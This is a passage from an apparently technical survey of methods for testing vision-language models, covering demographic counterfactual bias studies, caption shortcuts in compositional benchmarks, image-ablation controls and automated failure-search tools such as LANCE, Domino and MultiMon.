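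Howard, Fraser and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals*, used the much larger SocialCounterfactuals set. They collected over 57 million texts from five open models and a smaller sample from GPT-4o. A program called Perspective rated each text's toxicity from 0 to 1, and they took the difference between the highest and lowest rating in each set:

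$$\text{MaxToxicity}=\max_g t_g-\min_g t_g$$

When the prompt asked for five keywords about the person, the average difference for race and gender was 0.12 for LLaVA 1.5 13B and 0.05 for GPT-4o. The open models generated text partly at random, so some of the difference would have appeared even among 12 texts about the same picture. The three parts of the dataset are also hard to compare, because sets with 30 images have more chances to produce an extreme score than sets with 10 or 12.

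The breakdown of the most toxic texts by group is stronger evidence. Among the sets with the largest differences, pictures of Black people accounted for 40% to 50% of the most toxic texts but only a sixth of the images. When physical type and gender varied, pictures labelled "obese" accounted for 60% to 80% of the most toxic texts but only a fifth of the images. Perspective may rate a plain mention of someone's weight as toxic, so the result for obesity could be exaggerated. However, the models also gave these people lower job-performance ratings, which don't depend on Perspective. GPT-4o refused to describe them 4% to 6% of the time, about five times its refusal rate for other groups.

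The study also covers age. Models used the fewest words associated with competence for pictures of old people and pictures labelled "obese". The words they used unusually often for old men included both "grumpy" and "wise".

Some of the bias probably comes from the language model. When the researchers replaced the picture with a sentence describing who was in it, the differences in toxicity correlated with those of the full VLM (0.50 to 0.77). The picture may therefore do little more than identify a group, which triggers the language model's associations with that group.

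Adding an instruction to the prompt helped some models but not others. One of the five instructions the researchers tried lowered the 90th percentile of MaxToxicity by 0.16 to 0.21 for three models but raised it by 0.08 for the smallest model, LLaVA-Gemma.

### New faces in real photographs

*Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) started with 48 real photographs of people in six occupations. Nano Banana Pro, a Google image editor, changed each face to show ten combinations of race and gender, producing 480 images. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

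In the first task, models were shown two versions of the same photograph and asked to choose one. Between a man and a woman, they tended to pick the man as the higher earner and the woman as safer to approach. In 79% of the group pairings, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always picked the same group as the higher earner, and GPT-5 did so in 71%. On the safety question, Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always picked the same group in 3% of pairings and GPT-5 in 7%.

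These percentages measure how consistent a preference is, not how large. A model that valued one person's work at $100,001 and another's at $100,000 would pick the first every time. When the models chose a salary bracket for one picture at a time, they still favoured men, but Gemini's gap was among the smaller ones. For education, GPT-5 tended to favour men when comparing two pictures but women when judging one, so testers using different formats could reach opposite conclusions.

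In the third task, the models recommended a salary based on a portrait and a short biography. Changing only the face could change the recommendation. The salary gaps were largest for chief executives, and their size and direction varied between models and occupations.

Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's answers on their images with its answers on VisBias, a set of ordinary photographs in which clothing and surroundings vary too. For salary, the divergence between each gender's answers and the overall distribution was about twice as large on the ordinary photographs, which suggests that the rest of the picture contributes to the apparent gender gap. The comparison is only approximate, because the two sets contain different people and scenes.

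The method is spreading to other attributes. For example, *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) applies it to cultural bias.

### What else changes with the person

Image generators have their own stereotypes. When Howard and colleagues checked SocialCounterfactuals, they found that for "football player", Stable Diffusion drew American football for white, Black and Latino people but soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern people. A model that associates the word "football" with either sport will then seem to prefer certain races. Stable Diffusion also failed to draw any male midwives or maids in the images they sampled.

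In the 2024 study, Howard and colleagues repeated their main prompts with the real photographs in PATA, and the open models again wrote the most toxic text about Black people. Image generation can't explain this result, but the people in PATA are not in matched scenes, so their surroundings could have contributed. Differences in setting are a poor explanation for the result on the closely matched generated pictures, so the two results together are more convincing than either alone.

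Editing only the face in a real photograph avoids most changes to the scene, but Chen and colleagues note that it can alter the person's expression, apparent age, hair or collar. It can also put a man's face on a woman's body. Changing the clothes to match would remove this mismatch, but then the clothes could affect the model's answer. Chen and colleagues report that their main findings held up in checks for mismatched bodies and altered expressions.

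In 2018, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann raised a more basic objection, arguing that race and gender are not separate parts that can be swapped while the rest of a person's life stays the same. The 2024 study accepts this for people but replies that its test changes images, which have no life history. This fairly defends the claim that a model responds to how someone looks, but the test does not show how the model would treat real applicants, whose photographs also differ in clothing and setting. The images also show each group through features that an image generator associates with it, so people who look less typical of their group are largely missing.

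The right answer is also harder to define than it is for a cow on a beach. A model's judgement of whether someone is a doctor or a nurse should not depend on the person's gender or skin colour. But when a model writes a life story for the person in a picture, Fraser and Kiritchenko doubt that the stories should be indistinguishable, since a story about a Black character might reasonably mention discrimination. They found that such stories often relied on a stereotype of childhood poverty, so a tester has to read the stories as well as measure how much they differ.

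## What a model can score without looking, and how wording changes the result

A model can pick the right caption without seeing the image. *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar* (Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an example from ARO, a test of binding, where one photograph comes with the captions "The boy is playing in the park" and "The park is playing in the boy". Wording can also make a model fail, for instance when a class name is ambiguous or a question suggests the wrong answer.

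### Captions that give the answer away

Many tests of this kind take a correct caption and produce the wrong one by a fixed rule, such as swapping two nouns or shuffling all the words. A language model can often detect the result. It gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the caption's score is the sum of the logarithms:

$$\log P(C)=\sum_{i}\log P(c_i\mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})$$

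After "the park is playing in the", the word "boy" is very unlikely, so the wrong caption gets a lower score.

*SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how well such clues alone can identify the right caption, using two models that receive only text: Vera, which rates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. On nine of ten tasks from three existing tests, one of the two beat all 17 CLIP models. On ARO's attribute cases, Vera scored 82.6% and the best CLIP model 63.4%. When the wrong captions were shuffled versions of the right one, the grammar checker picked the right caption from five about 75% of the time, while no CLIP model scored much above 50%.

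CLIP's low scores on ARO are still evidence of a weakness, because CLIP failed even though a model could pick the right caption from the text alone. High scores are harder to interpret. For example, NegCLIP's 71% on the attribute cases is lower than Vera's score without the pictures.

### How SugarCrepe removed the clues

Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write the wrong captions for their own benchmark, SugarCrepe, with instructions to keep them grammatical and sensible. Given the caption "Two adult bears play fight in the water", an older method had changed "water" to "soda", while ChatGPT replaced the bears with a flock of ducks. People then removed captions that still fitted the picture, which can happen when "child" is changed to "girl".

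In the last stage, Hsieh and colleagues balanced the remaining clues. For each example, they subtracted the wrong caption's plausibility score from the right one's, and did the same for grammar. They divided the possible pairs of differences into a 100 × 100 grid and kept equal numbers of examples from opposite cells. Suppose the right caption is slightly more plausible and more grammatical in 30 examples, and less so by the same amounts in 10. The procedure keeps all 10, plus a random 10 of the 30. Choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption then works half the time.

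The final set has 7,512 examples. Vera and the grammar checker scored 49% to 50% on it, which the balancing guarantees. On captions with swapped objects or attributes, the CLIP models scored between 50% and 75%, and people scored 99% to 100%.

SugarCrepe also found that fine-tuning CLIP on swapped captions helped less than earlier tests had suggested. Models fine-tuned with these captions as hard negatives scored 94.5% on swaps made by the older rules, compared with 68.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the figures were 76.2% and 70.8%. Hsieh and colleagues conclude that the models had mostly learned to recognise the artificial captions.

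### The clues that remained

The balancing removed only the clues that two particular models could detect. Udandarao and colleagues tried other models on SugarCrepe, including LLaMA 2 and a captioning model they trained on web images and text but tested without images.

| Model | Added attribute | Swapped attributes | Replaced object | Average of all seven types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, with the image | 68.2% | 64.0% | 90.9% | 72.9% |
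| LLaMA 2 13B, total score | 93.6% | 69.5% | 46.3% | 70.9% |
| LLaMA 2 13B, average score per token | 51.6% | 71.5% | 43.2% | 52.5% |
| Captioning model, no image | 99.1% | 77.6% | 58.5% | 79.0% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on MS-COCO | 99.3% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 82.4% |

LLaMA does well when the wrong caption adds an attribute because that caption is longer, and each extra word usually lowers the total score. Averaging the score over the tokens (words or parts of words) removes the correct caption's advantage, and accuracy falls to about chance.

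Writing style is another clue to the right caption, because people wrote the right captions for MS-COCO and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones. Fine-tuning on MS-COCO fitted the captioning model more closely to the human style and raised its accuracy on replaced objects by 13 points. CLIP is still far more accurate on those examples, so many of them require the picture.

Two close relatives of the grammar checker used for filtering averaged about 68%, compared with 52.7% for the checker itself, so filtering had left clues in the captions. Udandarao and colleagues therefore recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source instead of relying on a filter. The same applies to images, because if the right picture is a photograph and the wrong one is generated, a model may recognise the generated one by its texture.

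A text-only score shows that the text contains a clue, but not that a particular VLM used it. CLIP evidently made little use of the length of the added words, or it would have scored higher on those examples.

### Correcting for common captions

A generative VLM can score a caption by the probability $P(t\mid i)$ of writing text $t$ for image $i$. This probability also depends on how common the text is. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of people posing in a kitchen. The model may give "people are cooking in a kitchen" a higher score than the correct caption because people in kitchens are usually cooking.

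Their correction follows from Bayes' rule. They assume that a given caption goes with the same kinds of picture in training and in the test, so $P(i\mid t)$ stays the same and only the frequency of the captions changes:

$$P_{\text{test}}(t\mid i)\propto P(i\mid t)\,P_{\text{test}}(t)\propto P_{\text{train}}(t\mid i)\,\frac{P_{\text{test}}(t)}{P_{\text{train}}(t)}$$

The tester rarely knows how common each caption is in the test. Lin and colleagues assume that its probability is proportional to $P_{\text{train}}(t)^{1-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which gives the score

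$$\frac{P_{\text{train}}(t\mid i)}{P_{\text{train}}(t)^{\alpha}}$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ keeps the language prior in the score, while setting $\alpha=1$ removes it completely, on the assumption that all test captions are equally likely beforehand. Lin and colleagues estimate $P_{\text{train}}(t)$ by giving the model one to three images of random noise and measuring how likely it is to write the caption.

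Suppose the model gives "cooking" a probability of 12 in a million for the kitchen photograph and "posing" 10 in a million. With noise images, the figures are 6 and 2 in a million. Full correction gives "cooking" a score of 12/6 = 2 and "posing" 10/2 = 5, so the correct caption, "posing", scores higher.

The table shows results for BLIP. Guessing would give 20% on the shuffled captions and 50% on the other tests.

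| Test | Noise instead of the image | With the image, $\alpha=0$ | With the image, $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, shuffled Flickr captions | 99.1% | 99.5% | 44.5% |
| ARO, relations | 87.6% | 89.1% | 68.1% |
| ARO, attributes | 80.7% | 95.3% | 87.9% |
| SugarCrepe, swaps | 77.1% | 91.0% | 85.5% |

The image adds almost nothing to BLIP's scores on shuffled captions and relations. It matters more for attributes, where BLIP still scores 87.9% without the prior. Removing the prior also lowers accuracy on SugarCrepe's swaps, which suggests that the prior helps BLIP identify the right captions there. Removing only part of the prior gave the best result, 92.4%.

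Removing the caption prior helps when common captions are no more likely to be right than rare ones. On Winoground, it raised LLaVA 1.5's text score from 36.3% to 44.3%. The image score stayed at 37.0% because it compares two images with the same caption, so the correction divides both probabilities by the same number.

BLIP's accuracy at choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet class names rose from 18.6% to 36.2% with full correction. LLaVA's and MiniGPT-4's scores on CounterAnimal also came from the likelihood of each animal's name, so this result supports the suspicion that word frequency lowered them.

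### What some Winoground items test instead

Winoground's scoring prevents a model from passing without the images, but some of its items are hard for reasons other than binding. *Why is Winoground Hard?* gives the 400 items six kinds of tag:

- **Non-compositional:** the swapped words change meaning, as in "banana split" or "fishing for compliments".
- **Ambiguously correct:** a caption fits both pictures or neither, unless one sees all the alternatives.
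- **Visually difficult:** an important detail is small, blurred or hidden in the background.
- **Unusual image:** the picture is unrealistic or very strange.
- **Unusual text:** the wording is awkward, as in "the water rests below the sail".
- **Complex reasoning:** the item needs outside knowledge, such as the French words for hot and cold.

Only 171 items have no tag, and the paper treats these as the direct test of binding. CLIP beat chance on all three Winoground scores only for the non-compositional items, so the flawed items can't explain all of its failures.

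CLIP's group score was zero on the 38 visually difficult items, which is weak evidence for the paper's suggestion that the pictures may not give the model enough visible detail. A model with CLIP's overall group score of about 8% would pass only about three of 38 items on average, and would pass none about 4% of the time.

CLIP and LXMERT, an older VLM, both do poorly under Winoground's strict scoring, but CLIP recognises much more of what the pictures contain. On an easier task, CLIP ranked the right caption among its top ten out of 800 for 78.4% of the pictures, compared with 15.6% for LXMERT.

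### Answering questions without an image

Generative VLMs can also guess some answers from the wording of the question. Lin and colleagues note that in an early dataset of questions about images, the answer to questions beginning "Is there a clock" was "yes" 98% of the time. A language model may also have learned an answer, such as the number of stars on the US flag, from its training text. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) reports that models trained only on text can perform some visual tasks without ever having processed an image. A no-image score above chance therefore doesn't prove that a model has memorised the test.

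MMStar, a 2024 benchmark, includes only questions that people judged to need the picture. It also compares a VLM's no-image score with the score of the language model the VLM was built from. If the VLM does better, its visual training may have included some of the test questions.

Each item in NaturalBench, also from 2024, has two images and two questions, and each question has a different answer for each image. As with Winoground, a model that ignores the images can't be right for both of them.

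### Five versions of a medical image

Zafar, Murali and colleagues compared several ways of removing or changing the image in *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (July 2026). They asked the same question with the real scan or slide, a plain grey image, the real image cut into patches and shuffled, a look-alike image, and no image at all. They also tried blur and similar damage. The main test used 100 questions from each of four medical collections.

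Three of the models are Qwen2.5-VL 7B with further training. One was trained on medical text, another on medical questions with images, and the third, CORAL, was rewarded for changing its answer when the picture was replaced with a similar-looking one.

| Model | Real | Grey | Shuffled | No image | Same answer after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 56.5% | 43.5% | 43.8% | 34.5% | 51.8% |
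| Trained on text questions | 56.3% | 44.8% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 50.0% |
| Trained on image questions | 58.8% | 46.3% | 48.8% | 54.8% | 60.3% |
| CORAL | 63.3% | 51.0% | 46.8% | 50.8% | 69.8% |

The model trained on image questions lost only 4 points when it received no image, so its training did not make its score depend much on the pictures. Yet it lost 12.5 points with a grey image, which also contains no medical information. The original Qwen model showed the opposite pattern, losing 22 points with no image and 13 with a grey one. It may have answered less readily when a question mentioned a picture that wasn't there. Because the measured contribution of the image depends on what replaces it, a tester should report both results.

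Zafar and colleagues also report a "visual hallucination rate", the share of questions that a model gets wrong with the real image but right with the shuffled one. The rate was 14.0% for Qwen and 6.0% for CORAL, which they interpret as a safety improvement. But a model that never changed its answer would have a rate of zero, and CORAL changed its answer less often than Qwen. The share of questions that the model got right only with the real image was also lower, at 22.5% for CORAL and 26.8% for Qwen. Lucky guesses on shuffled images also raise the hallucination rate, so its name is misleading.

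Another measure, the visual benefit rate, is meant to be the share of questions that a model gets right with the image and wrong without it. For all four models, the published rate equals accuracy with the image minus accuracy without it. The share would equal that difference only if no model ever got a question wrong with the image and right without it, which is very unlikely, so the published rate is probably the difference in accuracy.

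In a separate test of four models with 500 questions per collection, replacing each picture with the most similar one lowered accuracy by at most 6.5 points on medical questions and by 48 to 61 points on general ones. Zafar and colleagues see this as a sign that the models make little use of medical images. But accuracy on medical questions was already low, so it had less room to fall.

The look-alikes may also be flawed. For CORAL's training, Zafar and colleagues required only that the two pictures have different recorded answers. If one picture came with "Is there a fracture?" and the other with "Is the heart enlarged?", the answers could differ even though both pictures show a fracture, and the original answer would still be right after the swap. To rule this out, an expert would need to answer the original question for each new picture.

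### How wording changes the score

CLIP's accuracy depends on the text around a class name. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points on ImageNet by putting "a photo of a" before each name, and another 3.5 by averaging over 80 such templates. On CounterAnimal, the same kind of averaging reduced one CLIP model's accuracy drop by almost 7 points, so wording can also affect measured reliance on backgrounds. A class name may also be ambiguous, since "crane" can mean a bird or a machine.

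A synonym can change the result even when the effect of the background stays the same. In the invented polar bear example, the similarities to "polar bear" and "brown bear" are 0.31 and 0.29 on snow, and 0.29 and 0.30 on a lawn, so the answer flips. If the tester writes "grizzly" instead of "brown bear", and this scores 0.015 lower with both pictures, "polar bear" wins by 0.035 on snow and by 0.005 on the lawn. The lawn still shifts the gap by 0.03, but this no longer appears in the flip rate. Repeating the test with several names would reveal the effect.

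Generative VLMs that tend to answer "yes" do well when an object has been inserted and badly when one has been removed, so a test needs both kinds of edit. The order of the options also matters if a model tends to pick one position. For example, a model that can answer 60% of the questions and otherwise picks option A will score 70% if the right answers are spread evenly over four positions, and 76% if 40% of them are in position A. Asking each question four times, with the right answer in a different position each time, and counting it only if all four responses are right, brings the score back to 60%.

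Leading questions make wrong answers harder to interpret. Vo and colleagues give the example "Is the mouse smaller than the cat?", asked about a picture in which the cat is smaller. A wrong "yes" could come from the question's wording or from what the model knows about cats. They list four earlier tests with leading text, on which the best reported scores ranged from 31.4% to 89.4%. VLMBias uses neutral questions, and the best of their five main models scored 20.25% on it, so a test can be hard without leading text. Comparing these scores doesn't measure the effect of leading questions, because the pictures and models differ too.

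A tester could measure that effect by asking about the same picture with and without the leading text. Vo and colleagues did something similar by writing the subject's name on the image, which lowered the models' scores by 2 to 6 points. Some measures are more sensitive to wording. In tests by Gavrikov and colleagues, changing the prompt shifted InternVL-Chat 1.1's shape bias by 23 points.

### Controls for visual reliance

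Each control rules out a different explanation for a model's score:

| Control | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Several text-only models choose between the captions | An obvious clue in the captions, at least one that these models can detect |
| The VLM answers with no image, a grey image and a shuffled image | A score that comes mainly from the question |
| The same question has different answers for two images, and only complete pairs count | Any strategy that ignores the images |
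| A look-alike replaces the image, and a person checks the new answer | Answers based only on the general type of picture |
| The options change places and the question changes wording | A preference for a position or phrase |
| The question is neutral | An answer suggested by the question |

Paired images are the strongest single control, because a model can't pass using the text alone. But passing shows only that the image affected the answer. If one image shows a polar bear on snow and the other a brown bear on grass, a model can pass by looking at the ground. To rule that out, the pair must change the bear and keep the background the same.

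## Using language models to search for failures

In the tests described so far, a person decided what to change, such as the background behind a cow or the number of legs on a dog. Such tests find only failures that someone has thought of. Few testers would think to check whether an ImageNet classifier still recognises a dog sled when schnauzers pull it instead of huskies. Since 2022, researchers have automated much of the search for failures, often with a language model that proposes what to test.

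### LANCE

Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, found the dog-sled problem by editing captions. A photograph can change in countless ways, but a caption names only a few things, and a language model can easily replace one of them. LANCE does the following for each labelled photograph:

1. BLIP-2, a captioning model, describes the photograph in at least 20 words.
2. A language model changes one element of the caption: the subject, the object, an adjective, the background or the type of image (from a photo to a painting, for example). The model is LLaMA-7B, fine-tuned on about 600 sample edits from GPT-3.5.
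3. A sentence-comparison model discards an edit if the new words are too close in meaning to the class name, which could make the label wrong, or to the words they replace.
4. Stable Diffusion edits the photograph to match the new caption, using the same Prompt-to-Prompt method as COCO-Counterfactuals. CLIP then filters the results. The picture and the caption must change in similar directions, and the new picture must match the new caption better than the old one.
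5. The tested model classifies both pictures, $x$ and $x'$, and LANCE records how much the probability of the correct class $y$ changes:

$$\Delta p = |\,p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')\,|$$

6. LANCE groups the edits into five clusters, using CLIP's embeddings of the old and new words, and ranks the clusters by their average $\Delta p$.

Because of the absolute value, edits that raise the model's confidence also count. The steps that make the pictures don't use the tested model's answers, so every model gets the same pictures. The search for one model's weaknesses happens only in the final ranking.

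Prabhu and colleagues used LANCE to make 781 edited pictures from 750 photographs in 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious features. The table shows accuracy on the originals and on three kinds of generated picture.

| Model | Original | Regenerated, no edit | Random word changed | LANCE edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.9% | 78.8% | 74.0% |
| ViT-B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 81.9% | 79.0% |
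| ConvNeXt | 85.4% | 85.2% | 85.8% | 81.2% |
| CLIP | 56.3% | 55.9% | 50.1% | 48.3% |

Regenerating the photographs hardly changed accuracy, so image generation alone doesn't explain the drops. CLIP's accuracy fell by the most points, but it also started much lower. The edits divided its odds of a correct answer by about 1.4, the same as for ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt. These results are weak evidence about the effects of web training, because the appendix describes all the tested models as trained on ImageNet labels. That description leaves it unclear whether the CLIP model was zero-shot.

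Edits to the background changed the models' confidence most, followed by edits to the type of image. The clusters also pointed to more specific cues. For example, ResNet-50's confidence in "howler monkey" depended on the colour of the background, and its confidence in "seat belt" depended on the type of vehicle.

Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 caption edits by hand and found that 89% changed the intended element. They also asked 15 people to rate 50 edited pictures. On a five-point scale, the pictures scored 4.2 for realism and 4.5 for avoiding unnecessary changes, but only 3.7 for carrying out the edit (3.3 for background edits). The original label was still plausible for 95% of the pictures.

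The other 5% matter because the drops in accuracy are only 4 to 8 points. ResNet-50 classified 80% of the originals correctly, so wrong labels could account for up to 4 of the 5.8 points it lost. In one such case, LANCE turned a typewriter into a stapler, which removed the "space bar" that the label referred to. The mix of classes may also contribute, because every class has 50 originals but some have many more edited pictures than others. Comparing each edited picture with its own original would remove the effect of the class mix.

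### Sorting errors in existing photographs

Another approach needs no image generator. It searches a labelled set of photographs for a slice, a group that shares some feature and on which the model often fails. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, do this in three steps. They embed every picture with CLIP or a similar model, sort the pictures into groups, and find a phrase to describe each group. The sorting maximises

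$$\ell=\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j}P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where $S_j$ means that a picture belongs to group $j$, $z_i$ is the picture's embedding, $y_i$ its label and $\hat y_i$ the tested model's answer. With a low $\gamma$, the groups mainly reflect what the pictures look like. A higher $\gamma$ gives more weight to the type of error, so that empty skies wrongly labelled "bird" end up together. To name a group, Domino subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class from the average embedding of the group. It then picks the phrase that best matches the difference from a list of thousands.

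Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known group of inputs on which the model did poorly. Their method, Domino, found the group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But the much simpler method of sorting pictures by true and predicted label did better on photographs where a spurious correlation had caused the weakness, which are the cases that matter most for finding shortcuts.

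*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) looks for images that break a correlation in the training data. Suppose most aeroplanes in a training set are in the sky and most chickens are on the ground. An ordinary network may memorise the few chickens in the air, which hides its reliance on the background. FACTS therefore trains a network with a strong penalty on large weights, so that it learns mainly the background. This network confidently misclassifies the images that break the correlation. FACTS then uses the network's scores and CLIP embeddings to sort each class into groups.

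They tested FACTS on NICO++, a set of photographs of objects in different settings, using a version in which about 95% of the pictures with a given setting belonged to one class. For each group that FACTS should have found, they took the ten most typical pictures from the best-matching group it did find. On average, 62% of these pictures belonged to the correct group, compared with 27% for Domino. Using only the network's scores gave 58% and using only the CLIP embeddings gave 38%, so most of the useful information came from the network that had learned the shortcut.

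FACTS finds correlations that a model could exploit, but the model being tested may not exploit them. It also needs labelled training data, and the data CLIP collected from the web isn't labelled. Like Domino, it can only group existing photographs. If a model often fails on birds at sunset, the group doesn't show whether the colour of the sky or the poor light causes the failures. Comparing the model's results on a photograph and a copy with only one of these changed could help show which it is.

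### Letting earlier results guide the search

*Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (2022) presents AdaVision, in which a language model proposes what to test and a person steers it towards promising failures. Unlike LANCE, AdaVision uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. The paper reports that this adaptive process uncovers more bugs, and that fine-tuning on them improves the model's performance on the same kinds of failure. The person can reject meaningless proposals early, but the search takes up their time.

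Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, also had a language model direct the search. In their system, SAIA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes short programs that generate and edit pictures and record the tested model's scores. When it reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of Claude writes prompts for two sets of new pictures. Both sets show the target object, but only one includes the suspected cue. If the two sets' average scores are too close, SAIA looks for a better explanation and tries again.

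In one run, SAIA first concluded that a model detected teddy bears more strongly in educational settings. In the new pictures, the high scores seemed to come from a child interacting with the bear, so SAIA tested that in the next round. SAIA usually stops after two to four rounds and never runs more than ten.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models in which they had planted a known dependence. For instance, one bird detector gave its full score only if the bird was on a beach. SAIA did better on these models than versions of it without the self-check. SAIA's reports also indicated that CLIP recognises teachers by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Relying on crosswalks is more worrying, since a car must also detect people who cross elsewhere.

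### Sentences that CLIP encodes alike

Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, searched for failures without labels or pictures. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to two sentences that describe different scenes, it must have encoded at least one of them badly. Their system, MultiMon, compares all pairs of sentences in a collection and picks the 150 with the highest CLIP similarity among those that score below 0.7 with another text encoder. GPT-4 then describes the patterns in these pairs, such as ignoring negation or confusing "a few" with "many", and writes new pairs that fit each description.

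GPT-4 described 14 patterns, and the weaker GPT-3.5 described eight. For 12 of GPT-4's patterns, at least half of the new pairs had a CLIP similarity above 0.88, which was the criterion for success. Without the collected pairs, language models named only two of the 14 patterns.

A similarity of 0.88 doesn't mean that CLIP would confuse the two sentences when it matches them to a picture. Two embeddings of length 1 with that similarity are $\sqrt{2-2\times 0.88}\approx 0.49$ apart, so a picture's similarity to one could exceed its similarity to the other by up to 0.49. At CLIP's usual scale, a gap of 0.03 is enough to decide most answers. There is better evidence of errors in image generators, many of which use CLIP to encode the prompt. In a manual check, five generators made errors on 80.0% of MultiMon's pairs and 20.5% of a baseline's.

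### Searching inside CLIP

*From What to How* looked for unexpected cues in CLIP's image embeddings. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few components from a large set. Theirs had 30,000 components, with 64 active for any one picture. They estimated how much component $j$ adds to the picture's similarity $s$ to a text by multiplying its activation $a_j$ by its effect on $s$:

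$$R_j \approx a_j\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial a_j}$$

They first calculated the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of this contribution over real pictures of a class. They then looked at pictures from other classes that also scored highly for the class name, and flagged a component if

$$z=\frac{R_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}>3$$

For the bird class "crane", a component that responds to building machinery should add little to the score of a bird photograph. If it adds a lot to the score of a picture of a building site, the method flags it, and a person then reviews the pictures.

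The search found more than 220 failures in CLIP ViT-B/16. The table lists the four kinds of failure. It also gives the change in AUC, which shows how much a fuller class description and several prompt templates helped CLIP rank real examples above the misleading pictures.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Change in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings, such as "crane" | 76 | +0.151 |
| Compound names, such as "Egyptian cat" | 78 | +0.055 |
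| Writing in the picture | 21 | +0.117 |
| Spurious cues | 57 | −0.005 |

About two-thirds of the cases come from the class name, and better wording reduces that problem. It does nothing for the spurious cues.

The linear classifiers were trained on CLIP's own image embeddings, so comparing them with CLIP's text prompts tests two ways of using the same features, not CLIP against an ordinary ImageNet classifier. The classifiers handled writing and ambiguous names better than the prompts did, but spurious cues worse. This result was partly inevitable, because a classifier that learns only class numbers can't confuse two meanings of "crane", and the search started from the prompts' errors. Both facts favored the classifiers, which makes the prompts' advantage on spurious cues more notable, although the test of those cues also included 50 from Spurious ImageNet, a set chosen to mislead ImageNet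 classifiers.

### What the searches miss

A language model can propose only changes that it can put into words. Prabhu and colleagues acknowledge this about LANCE, which is also limited by what the caption mentions. If BLIP-2's caption leaves out a faint watermark, LANCE won't remove it. SAIA's 130 test models can't show how serious the limit of wording is, because Li and colleagues had to name each planted cue to build them.

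Searching CLIP's components doesn't require anyone to name a cue in advance, but someone still has to recognise it afterwards. Most components in one CLIP model had low visual consistency, meaning the pictures that activated each one most had little obvious in common, so a reviewer could easily dismiss a real cue as noise.

Several of these methods also depend on CLIP to organise the search. If CLIP gives nearly the same embedding to a cup on the left of a plate and one on the right, Domino has little basis for separating them, even if the tested model fails on only one of them. LANCE's filter, like the one in COCO-Counterfactuals, tends to discard edits that CLIP doesn't detect. *From What to How* uses another CLIP model to label its components, and notes that this model may have spurious associations of its own.

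MultiMon looks for pairs of captions that CLIP wrongly encodes as similar, but it discards any pair that its second encoder also rates as similar. Tong and colleagues note that many pairs with different meanings score above this similarity cut-off, so MultiMon misses them. These may well include captions that differ only in which animal is orange.

Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino can give a false sense of security. They also ask whether embeddings trained on web data make failures on under-represented groups harder to find.

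### Testing a suspected failure on new images

A search over many groups will find some with high error rates by chance. FACTS sorted each of the six NICO++ classes into 36 groups, for a total of 216. If a model had an error rate of 20% on every kind of picture and each group contained 20 pictures, about seven of the 216 groups would still have an error rate of 40% or more by chance. On new pictures of the same kinds, the error rate for those groups would be about 20%.

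Domino's groups especially need testing on new pictures, because Domino uses the model's errors to form them. A high error rate on the pictures used to form a group is partly a result of how they were chosen. Eyuboglu and colleagues fitted the groups on one set of pictures and evaluated them on another. A user can go further by collecting new photographs that fit a group's description before looking at the model's answers.

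LANCE's 781 edits are split across 15 classes with five clusters each, which leaves about ten edits per cluster on average, so one or two large changes can put a cluster at the top. But Prabhu and colleagues did retest one finding, that ResNet-50 had trouble with paintings of sunglasses, more widely. They turned photographs from all 15 classes into paintings, and accuracy fell in all but one class.

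MultiMon and SAIA have the advantage of including new examples in the search. However, SAIA can repeat its check up to ten times and, if no explanation passes, it returns the one that did best. That explanation may have done best by chance, so it should be tested on pictures that played no part in the choice. Ideally, these would be photographs or come from a different generator, because an artefact that one generator tends to add to pictures of classrooms could otherwise appear in both the search and the test.

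Editing the suspected cue is the most convincing check. In a case study on skin cancer, *From What to How* found that a linear classifier on top of a medical CLIP model relied on components for a red or pink background. When the researchers strengthened the red in the test images, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other skin lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. Accuracy would probably have fallen for both if the edit had only made the images harder to read. Instead, the red tint pushed the classifier towards "not melanoma", as predicted from the components.

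## Training on edited image-text pairs

Image-text pairs that expose a failure can also be used as training data. CLIP's original training rarely required it to distinguish "a red cube and a blue ball" from "a blue cube and a red ball", but training with both captions in the same batch does.

### A wrong caption in the batch

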